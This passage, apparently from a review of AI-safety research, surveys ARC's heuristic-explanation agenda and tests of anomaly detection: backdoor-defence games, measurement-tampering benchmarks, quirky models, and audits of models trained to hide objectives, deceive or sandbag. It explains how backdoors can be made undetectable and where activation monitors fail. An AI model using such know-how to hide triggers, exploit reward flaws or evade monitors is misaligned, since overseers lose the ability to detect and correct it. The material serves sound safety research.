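With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so each needs one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which reduces this to about 0.415 bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates alone barely reduces the total, but together with the pattern of AND and OR gates it shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. For every input, one half or the other is TRUE, so the output is always TRUE and needs no bits. Hilton had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to make the other, so there was no further structure to find.

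In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but for a large network it usually wouldn't be. Jason Gross and colleagues had trained a small network to find the largest of several numbers, then proved lower limits on its accuracy. The longest proof checked every input and gave the exact figure. Shorter proofs used the network's structure but guaranteed less, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, even when the interaction is accidental. ARC's heuristic explanation of the same network estimated these interactions, and its figure was much closer to the true accuracy. But this estimate could have been wrong if the explanation had missed some of the network's structure.

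Interpretability researchers make similar assumptions when they describe circuits in a network. If they find that a neuron for curves in an early layer feeds one in a later layer, they assume that no other neuron cancels the effect unless they have found one that does. Surprise accounting would let a program make such assumptions without naming the neurons or describing them in human terms. Even a table of memorised facts would count as an explanation if no other had a lower surprise score. Surprise accounting also gives a reason to prefer some explanations that fit a network over others, although two could have the same score.

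ARC thought causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, was another plausible way to define an explanation, but expected it to meet similar difficulties. In causal scrubbing, a researcher states which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, replaces the activations that supposedly don't matter with ones from other inputs, and checks whether the behaviour persists. This tests the explanation by running the network on examples, so it can't reveal misbehaviour that occurs only in circumstances the examples don't cover. A heuristic argument could in principle reveal such misbehaviour, because it starts from the network's weights.

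### Outputs too rare to observe

In 2024, ARC tried to estimate how often a model will do something so rare that testers never see it, a more concrete task than defining explanations. A deceptive model might misbehave in one case in a billion during testing but much more often after deployment. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests choosing a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real situation at least a tiny probability. Developers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output over the whole distribution. The definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict, because such a broad distribution would also include odd inputs that cause harmless accidents.

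Wu and Hilton's experiments were much simpler. They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters, computer code and Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often a model's top prediction for what comes next would be a particular word or word fragment. Wu and Hilton found the true rates from about 4.3 billion samples and chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no cases.

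One type of method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the target more likely and corrects for having favoured them:

P(target) = average of [p(x) / q(x)] over inputs x drawn from q that produce the target, counting all others as 0

Here *p* is the original probability of an input and *q* is its probability during the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each success with that input counts as 1/1,000.

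The other type, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a successful input. The best version took the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and split each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumed the parts were independent and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 samples, this gives more than four billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target.

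To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both types of method beat ordinary sampling, but the importance sampling methods did better than extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's theory. Importance sampling looks for bad examples, as developers already do when they test models.

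Wu and Hilton still saw reasons to pursue the alternative to importance sampling. SHA-256 is a standard program that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but treating the output as random immediately gives the string's probability. A deceptive model could have a trigger that is just as hard to find. Also, training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to training it on the bad inputs the search has found, so it offers little new.

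Later work found faults in both types. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest targets, so its estimate is zero. The extrapolation method tends to overestimate rare events because uncorrelated activations can still be dependent. A few extreme values can occur together, and extreme values produce rare outputs. The presumption of independence is therefore weakest for rare outputs, which matter most here, unless someone has noticed the remaining dependencies.

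Even good results in this setting would be far from a test for deception. The words in the inputs were independent of each other, and the behaviour was a single word. A model that sabotages a project would do so over many steps, in highly structured text.

### The no-coincidence principle

All this work assumes that there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has argued that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain it. A trained network's success at its task is also a very unlikely fact about a long calculation, so ARC believes there is a reason for it too.

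Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, turned part of this belief into a mathematical statement in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the probability that none do is

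(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

or less than 1 in 10^444. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns all the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient program V that takes a circuit and a piece of advice π, and accepts or rejects them. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short π makes V accept, while for 99% of random circuits no π does. V may therefore accept some circuits that lack the property. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a well-known open question about whether statements of a certain kind always have short proofs.

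An earlier version used circuits that always output 1, but a program could check that well enough without an explanation by trying a few random inputs. In the new version, random trials help little when *n* is large, because even an ordinary circuit gives the forbidden output only once in every 2^n trials.

Some coincidences happen by chance because so many things could happen. Hilton addressed this concern by comparing how unlikely a coincidence is with the length of its description. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance, around ten should come true for no reason. The principle would apply only if many more did.

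Matolcsi found the principle doubtful even in mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture states that certain square grids of 1s and −1s exist for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it, so they were more or less committed to believing that either it was false or everyone had missed a simple reason for it. Even a proof of Neyman's conjecture would show only that useful advice exists, not that anyone could find it. A disproof might matter more, because ARC would then consider changing direction.

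### Competing with sampling

The work on rare outputs led ARC to a more general target, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. To estimate a network's average output, the obvious method is to run it on many random inputs and take the average. ARC conjectures that a program that analyses the network's structure can always do at least as well in the same time, given the right explanation. If the program has time for 1/ε² runs of the network, its estimate should satisfy

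(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

which is what sampling achieves on average.

ARC expects to do much better than sampling when a network has useful structure. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

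ARC also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the program must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, someone using sampling concludes that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic program that starts with an estimate of 0 for the average output adjusts it only for those hundred inputs, so the estimate barely changes until someone explains the pattern. This matters for detecting deception because a deceptive model can behave well in a hundred tests.

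The explanation ARC seeks could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. ARC contrasts its aim of a "full, algorithmic understanding" with the "partial, human understanding" that most interpretability researchers want. It requires a single explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network, to stop the explanation from simply containing the answers.

ARC plans to build this explanation while the network is training, using about as much computation as the training itself. One reason is that somebody could scramble a network's finished weights well enough that no practical analysis could recover its structure. This kind of scrambling defeated several ELK proposals. A program that had tracked the structure as it formed would already have a record of it. However, Matolcsi pointed out that a company may want to keep adapting a model it trained years earlier, and ARC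 can't go back to observe that training.

#### Random networks

By the end of 2025, ARC could match sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Its main result came in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studied plain networks that have random weights and replace negative numbers with zero at each layer. Given a particular network's weights, the paper's program estimates the network's average output without running it on any input.

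The calculation is easy for the first layer. Suppose a neuron receives two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8, and adds the results. The sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent and no longer follow bell curves. The program therefore passes a summary from layer to layer, made up of numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are covariances like the −1/16 in the small circuit. Higher orders describe connections among three or more neurons. Tracking more orders takes longer but gives a better estimate when the network is wide enough. The program applies the presumption of independence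 at each step by treating the connections it doesn't track as absent.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network with a fixed number of layers and *n* neurons in each, their method needs time proportional to n/ε² for high-precision estimates, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. Their proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, but the experiments used the usual function that replaces negative values with zero. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling at the highest order tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The program often takes longer in practice because nobody has optimised it for hardware.

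The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, and compared the method with sampling about 5,700 runs. Sampling that many runs is useless for probabilities well below 1 in 5,700, but with a similar amount of computation, the method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller.

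This is an advance, because the estimate comes from the weights and works on events that sampling would miss. But a random network has not been trained, so it contains no plan, goal or deception to find. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The next step, updating the explanation each time training changes the weights, would be much harder. Training can make a few high-order connections very important, and the present method would ignore them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

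ARC has since extended its methods to more problems involving random quantities. It also launched a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks. Progress on trained networks has been much slower. Mike Winer, another researcher at ARC, wrote in 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into useful advice. Winer thought the next step was to look for good simple examples, and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning.

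### Would the search find scheming?

In 2025, Matolcsi was most concerned about how a search could find explanations for a model trained on real data. The reason GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" lies in political history, not in the network. An explanation of the network therefore has to include some facts like this as unexplained assumptions. But if it can include any assumption, it might also include "the model behaves well whenever people test it", and then it would be useless for detecting deception.

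At the time, ARC planned to score explanations by how much they accounted for, and to limit the computation used to search for them. The score would have to direct the search to the right facts. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search rewarded for connecting them could use all its computation rediscovering gravity and never reach the model's intentions.

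Scheming is a particularly hard case because a model's secret plan to seize power later may not affect how well it performs in training. Leaving the plan out would then make the search's explanation of that performance no worse. Yet the search also has to ignore countless other details that don't affect performance. One reader suggested that a good score would automatically separate the plan from those details, much as models learn useful facts through gradient descent without anyone listing them. Matolcsi answered that gradient descent only has to find a model that performs well, and that a general preference for simplicity wouldn't rule out scheming. ARC needed a score that reliably picked out scheming, and Matolcsi saw no way to design one.

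ARC had also considered starting from a definition of catastrophe. A trusted but slow program would judge the model's actions, and the search would explain only the parts of the model that affected the program's verdicts. Matolcsi thought this might help but knew of no method for tracing the verdicts back to those parts.

Matolcsi also doubted explanations that rely on goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. No one could explain a world full of people and AI systems without reasoning like this. But "a capable AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the camera image equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

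Christiano replied in the comments in 2026, after returning to ARC, that its plan had changed. ARC now hoped to find one explanation of all the structure that a network had learned, instead of choosing which behaviours to explain. The explanation would have roughly as many parameters as the network and would leave out unimportant, unstructured details. A program would use it to answer ordinary questions about the model, with more computation for questions that needed more detail.

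The explanation would treat facts about the outside world differently from facts about the model's reasoning. The program could learn from data that "Obama" follows "Barack", because this is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the network. But "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts should prevent the program from taking it as given. The program would have to derive the good behaviour from the model's workings. Christiano accepted that ARC still had to decide which facts about the data to learn. ARC proposed learning whatever was needed to predict the model's performance, which should include everything the model could have learned about the world.

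This is a reasonable answer to the objection as Matolcsi stated it. If an explanation covers everything a network has learned, it will cover a secret plan whether or not the plan improves performance. The difficulty is now finding such an explanation. Christiano acknowledged that the changes made the agenda look much more ambitious and moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi, who had left ARC in January 2025, replied only that they no longer followed the work closely enough to discuss it.

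The change also affects how ARC's approach differs from full interpretability. In 2021, ARC wanted honest answers to a few plain questions, but by 2026 it wanted a complete account of a network's learned structure. No person needs to follow this account or recognise deception in it, but ARC has given up hope of explaining only a small part of the model. Winer wrote that nobody had managed to turn anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was mostly on hold while ARC worked on why models perform well.

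### Christiano's two bets

Christiano described the agenda as two bets when announcing a return to ARC as executive director in 2026. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, if someone simulates billiard balls and finds more of them on one side of the table than expected, people can eventually work out why, and their calculations will match the experiment. Christiano thought neural networks were more complicated but not different in kind, and considered this bet very likely to succeed.

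The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and usually explained them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, and ARC hopes that a similar search could explain it. Christiano put the chance of this below 50%. The history of mathematics supports the bet only to a limited extent, since people tend to study problems they have some hope of understanding, whereas gradient descent will use anything that lowers the loss.

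Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers unnecessary. To achieve them, ARC would have to automatically and efficiently explain models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about their behaviour that sampling can't answer. Matolcsi had earlier reported that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance of success, but Matolcsi's own estimate was practically zero.

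There is a case for trying this approach even if it is unlikely to succeed. Christiano guessed that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI had a 20% to 30% chance of failing before AI became broadly superhuman, and he wanted a different approach to be ready. If ARC was wrong, it also had a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Christiano saw ambitious interpretability research as quite similar to ARC's, especially if the interpretability results were reliable enough to use in training. Christiano thought ARC was significantly more likely to succeed, but wrote that people should judge the two in the same way.

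## Tests of anomaly detection: backdoors, tampered measurements and quirky models

Researchers can test an anomaly detector before anyone has a general theory of explanations. They need a model that gives similar outputs for two different reasons, and they must know which reason applies in each case. A backdoored model meets both requirements, because whoever planted the trigger knows which inputs activate the hidden behaviour.

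### Backdoors as a stand-in for deception

Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, explained that ARC studied backdoors because they resemble deceptive models. In the analogy, the clean model represents a fully cooperative AI and the backdoored model represents a deceptive one. The trigger represents a situation, rare in training, in which the deceptive AI stops cooperating.

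A defender could search the finished model for a backdoor or check each input as it arrives, but searching the model can be hopeless. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model misbehaves only when its input carries a valid signature, so testers without the key will practically never find an input that triggers the backdoor. The researchers also proved that, in some cases, even a defender who can read the whole model has no practical way to tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

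Checking inputs as they arrive is easier than finding a backdoor's trigger in advance, because the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it appears. It is also a reasonable approach to detecting deceptive AI, since developers can keep monitoring a model while they use it.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the task of recognising a trigger into a game:

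1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* from some class of functions that answer 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to tell which.

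The attacker knows the defender's method. The defender can read the function and run it on other random inputs.

The attacker must not see the trigger before choosing *f*. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 for exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose the *f* that answers 1 for it and an *f\** that answers 1 for some other random input. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would then receive a random-looking function and an input for which that function almost certainly answers 0, so the defender could do no better than guess.

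Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. A standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*, and 0 otherwise" have a VC dimension of 1. Changing *t* can produce either answer for any single number, but no value of *t* gives 1 for the number 3 and 0 for the number 5.

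With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − c × d × ε)

where *d* is the VC dimension and *c* stays between fixed limits as *d* grows. The defender therefore wins reliably if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in *d*. A rare trigger is harder to find by testing, but easier to recognise once it arrives, because the attacker has to choose a stranger function to make such a small exception.

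Suppose ε is one in 100,000 and *d* is 100. The defender runs the function on 20,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict its answer on the suspicious input. The chance that the sample includes any input on which *f* and *f\** differ is at most about one in five. If it includes none, a good prediction method will give the clean answer with an error rate of about 0.5%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the function's actual answer contradicts the vote.

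This defence is of little direct use for large neural networks. They are so flexible that its guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers, and its prediction method takes exponential time.

### What a fast defender can do

Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders limited to polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If a fast program can learn any function in a class from examples, the class also has a fast defence. But they proved that the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no fast defence if two common cryptographic assumptions are true. The first is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that a program can scramble circuits so that, when two circuits do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

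In the proof, the clean function is a scrambled circuit whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The backdoored circuit contains a damaged copy of the key that works for every input except the trigger, for which the circuit stores the opposite answer. After scrambling, no fast defender can do much better than guessing.

Neither assumption has a proof. Proving that one-way functions exist would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Both assumptions concern attacks that run in polynomial time, so a faster algorithm for a hard problem would not refute them if it still took longer than polynomial time.

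Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction. Christiano and colleagues thought it much more plausible that training would obscure a network's workings in a looser sense. They also pointed out that a defender with the original key would win easily. Developers, they argued, have comparable information about a real model because they can observe all of its training. This gives some support to ARC's plan to build its explanations during training.

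A faster kind of defence examines how the function computes its answer. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an endpoint, which gives the answer. Each check halves the share of random inputs that continue along a given path, so only about one in a million reaches a given endpoint 20 checks deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long path, and the defender can count the checks and flag the input if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs need 20 checks or more, so false alarms are rare. This defence takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues called such defences mechanistic and wanted more research on them, but had few examples.

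The main flaw in the analogy with deception is the random trigger, which makes the game winnable. Deceptive behaviour would come from a model's design and training data, and might not work for a randomly chosen trigger. Defences that train new functions are also less convincing against deception, because similar training would have produced the deceptive model. A defence that recognised how the model worked out that it was in training should carry over better. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that its theorems can inform us about deception only as far as the analogy holds.

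### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents tests much closer to the SmartVault. In each, a language model learns to predict several measurements of an outcome, and a detector built from the model must determine whether the outcome really happened.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How all of them can be wrong |
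|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A diamond is still in the vault after a short Python program runs | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | The program leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two checks |
| Stories | An AI in a story meets a profit target | An auditor's findings from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The AI forges the website and the records |
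| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Whether a rewritten version has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions on the list lead to similar changes |
| Program correctness | A function does what its description asks | Five to ten test cases | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests use only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted part. The detector is trained on measurements from both parts but gets no true answers for the untrusted part. Its score is the AUROC for telling real positives from fake positives. Every measurement is positive in both cases, but in a fake positive the outcome didn't happen.

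Probing for evidence of tampering worked best on most of the datasets. If some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. A probe learns to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, in the hope of also recognising tampering that makes every measurement positive. Another probe learns to distinguish trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. A method called exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which they are, so the prediction is less likely to depend on signs of tampering.

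On the diamond dataset, these methods scored 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89 respectively. They clearly beat the simplest methods, but a probe trained on the true answers did better. The detectors did about as well on kinds of action that never appeared in training, which matters because a real system might tamper in new ways. However, replacing Python's keywords and symbols with random letters barely changed the scores. Roger and colleagues took this as a hint that the models were mostly finding patterns in the data, without relying on their knowledge of Python.

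The results were worse on the other datasets. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best method on the stories but was still far from perfect. On program correctness, no method beat the simplest ones. The model for that dataset also predicted the measurements poorly, so it may have had little knowledge to elicit.

In one variation on the stories, the text stated whether the auditor would find inconsistencies or evidence of tampering. The evidence probe failed on this version, apparently because it learned whether the auditor would find evidence rather than whether tampering had occurred. Such a probe is close to the human simulator, since it tracks what an overseer would notice.

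The experimenters wrote or generated all the tampering, and no model had an incentive to hide it. This is an important limitation because training can produce models whose behaviour activation monitors do not detect.

### How much tampering detection would solve

The companion post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that tampering should be easier to detect than most hidden knowledge because failed attempts can leave evidence, such as conflicting footage from two cameras. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* compares this with the general problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, which lacks such specific structure. Researchers at OpenAI had not found methods that reliably improved results on the general problem.

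Roger and colleagues thought that detecting tampering would solve average-case narrow elicitation in almost all settings, provided people can measure the outcome reliably when there is no tampering. A reader who reviewed the post objected that people can't build such measurements for most of the important tasks. This is a serious restriction for one of the examples Roger and colleagues gave, AI systems that deliberately avoid producing good safety research. If people can't judge the research until it is complete, even a perfect tampering detector won't catch these systems.

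The same reader was disappointed that other researchers had hardly used the benchmark. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) did use it, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, trains several classifiers on the trusted data, where "there is a diamond" and "every sensor shows a diamond" give the same answers. It then trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier ends up tracking the diamond and another the sensors.

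Daniels and colleagues reported scores competitive with earlier methods, although ACE did not use the measurements from the untrusted part. Someone still has to choose the right classifier, however. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few correct labels for untrusted cases, but nobody has those labels in the SmartVault. ACE also assumes a minimum rate at which the two concepts give different labels, and on other datasets it performed poorly when the true rate was lower.

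### Quirky models with more names

Quirky models, which follow a faulty rule when the prompt contains the name "Bob" but not when it contains "Alice", allow a more direct test of anomaly detection. In 2024, EleutherAI made this test harder by replacing each name with a group of 16 names. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions containing four of the names that replaced "Alice". They then had to flag the questions with "Bob" replacements in a set of hard questions, which used 12 other names from each group.

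The simplest successful detector measured how far the model's activations were from their usual values. It used the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the activations normally vary:

distance² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

*a* is the list of activations for the new case, μ is their average on trusted cases, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary individually and together on those cases. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and in a new case they are 6 and 1 away from their averages. The squared distance is (6/2)² + (1/0.5)² = 13. Another scoring rule, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are.

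EleutherAI also tried giving the detector estimates of the activations' effects instead of the activations themselves. It estimated how much the model's answer would change if the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, were individually replaced by its average. The detector then looked for unusual patterns in these effects.

On Mistral 7B, the best detector that scored each case as it arrived had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.94 for the best detector that also used the whole unlabelled test set. The extra data probably helped because every anomaly came from the same faulty way of answering, so the anomalous cases resembled each other. EleutherAI noted that this advantage might disappear if each anomaly were of a new kind. A detector meant to catch a single catastrophic action also has to flag it before more examples are available.

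#### Scores by task

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, added Llama 3.1 8B and more types of detector. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The table gives some AUROCs for the local outlier factor, applied to either activations or estimated effects.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, effects | Llama, activations | Llama, effects |
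|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.51 | 0.96 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Detection was nearly perfect on much of the arithmetic but little better than guessing on sentiment. For city populations, the same method was nearly perfect on one model and close to chance on the other, although both had learned the faulty rule. An unintended complication was that the correct answers in the population dataset were almost all "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones, but the detector for Mistral worked despite this.

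Scores were generally lower on Llama, the more capable model. Johnston and colleagues compared only two models, too few to establish a trend, though it would be worrying if detection got worse as models became more capable. Llama's weaker quirks seem to explain part of the difference. Across tasks, its detection scores rose with the strength of the faulty behaviour, with a correlation of about 0.75.

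The best detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, compared with 0.96 where the answers differ. This is the most encouraging result, because it shows that the detector could distinguish two causes of the same output. However, the detector may have been picking up the model's recognition of a Bob-like name, which would be less useful against a model whose deception had no such simple cue.

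Trying more detectors added few independent checks, because scores from different activation-based methods were highly correlated across tasks and layers (0.97 and 0.99 in two comparisons). Effect-based detectors correlated less with these methods, at about 0.60, but simple combinations of the two types did not improve the results. Almost all the detectors worked well only when the activations for Alice and Bob were already far apart.

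Methods that did not look for outliers did worse. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.64 on Mistral. Another method, which repeated a question after suggesting that the answer might be "no" and measured how much the model's answer shifted, averaged 0.51.

EleutherAI had also tried the Mahalanobis detector on images altered to fool a classifier. It scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but no better than chance on one built to resist such images. Johnston and colleagues concluded that anomaly detectors might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably require better detectors and more realistic tests.

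### Statistical distance and explanations

The outlier detectors assume that an anomalous case produces unusual activations or effects. ARC instead proposed finding out why a behaviour normally occurs and testing whether that reason still applies. The outlier detectors measure only how far a case is from normal ones, so they can confuse a new mechanism with a familiar one that is handling unfamiliar inputs.

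EleutherAI's plots of activations for the city-population questions show how this could happen. In a middle layer of Mistral, Alice's and Bob's cases separated along the direction of greatest variation, and easy and hard questions for Alice separated along the direction of second-greatest variation. EleutherAI suggested that the second direction might just track city size. Distance from the trusted average includes both differences, although only the first reflects the faulty rule.

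Detectors based on effects are somewhat closer to ARC's idea because they estimate how parts of the model influence its answer. This may be why they did so well on sentence inference in Mistral, where the activations looked normal. But they still compare one list of numbers with another, without explaining why the model gives its answer. Their poor scores on other tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether real explanations would work, and the good scores on arithmetic don't show that ARC could find such explanations.

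Statistical checks can also miss a new mechanism whose parts all look ordinary. Thomas Read found an example while Christiano and colleagues were working on backdoors. In it, a formula with 30 input bits outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1. A backdoored version also outputs 1 when the first 29 bits are 1 and the last is 0, so the two differ on only one input in about a billion. If the backdoored formula is written plainly, one part checks whether the first 29 bits are all 1. This is true for about one in 500 million random inputs, so it would stand out on the trigger input.

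Read rewrote the same function to spread the check across many small steps. Every gate in this version receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a detector that looks for rare combinations at individual gates finds nothing unusual about the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggested that a defence could first rewrite the formula to expose the hidden check, but ARC has no equivalent method for trained neural networks.

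## Trials on models trained to hide something, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 researchers began training language models to keep a secret under questioning, unlike quirky models, which give wrong answers when the prompt mentions Bob but aren't trained to deny it. The researchers then compared ways of getting the secret out. Some methods read the network's activations, while others only required talking to the model.

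### The auditing game

The best-known trial is Anthropic's auditing game, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They invented a set of flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. They taught a language model about these flaws and trained it to exploit them and never admit doing so.

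Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

Access clearly helped, but the game doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search training documents that described the flaws in plain English. A developer auditing its own model would have the training data too, but that data wouldn't normally describe what the model had secretly learned.

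### A probe trained on simple lies

In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tried a method that takes much less compute. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple material, such as statements the model processed under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception by the same model, including hiding an insider trade and deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

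The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Even at these rates, false alarms would far outnumber the deceptive responses caught if deception were rare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance too weak for a robust defence.

### Starting the model's answer for it

The teams in the auditing game combined many tools. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared individual tools on three kinds of model trained to keep a secret.

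| Model | Secret | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word without saying it |
| Side constraint | An instruction such as "reply in Polish", written in Base64, a code made of letters, digits and a few symbols | Follows the instruction without revealing it |
| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | Gives answers that suit that gender |

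The auditor was a smaller language model that received a conversation and the output of one tool, then had to guess the secret. It had five guesses for the side constraint, because a whole instruction is harder to guess than a word.

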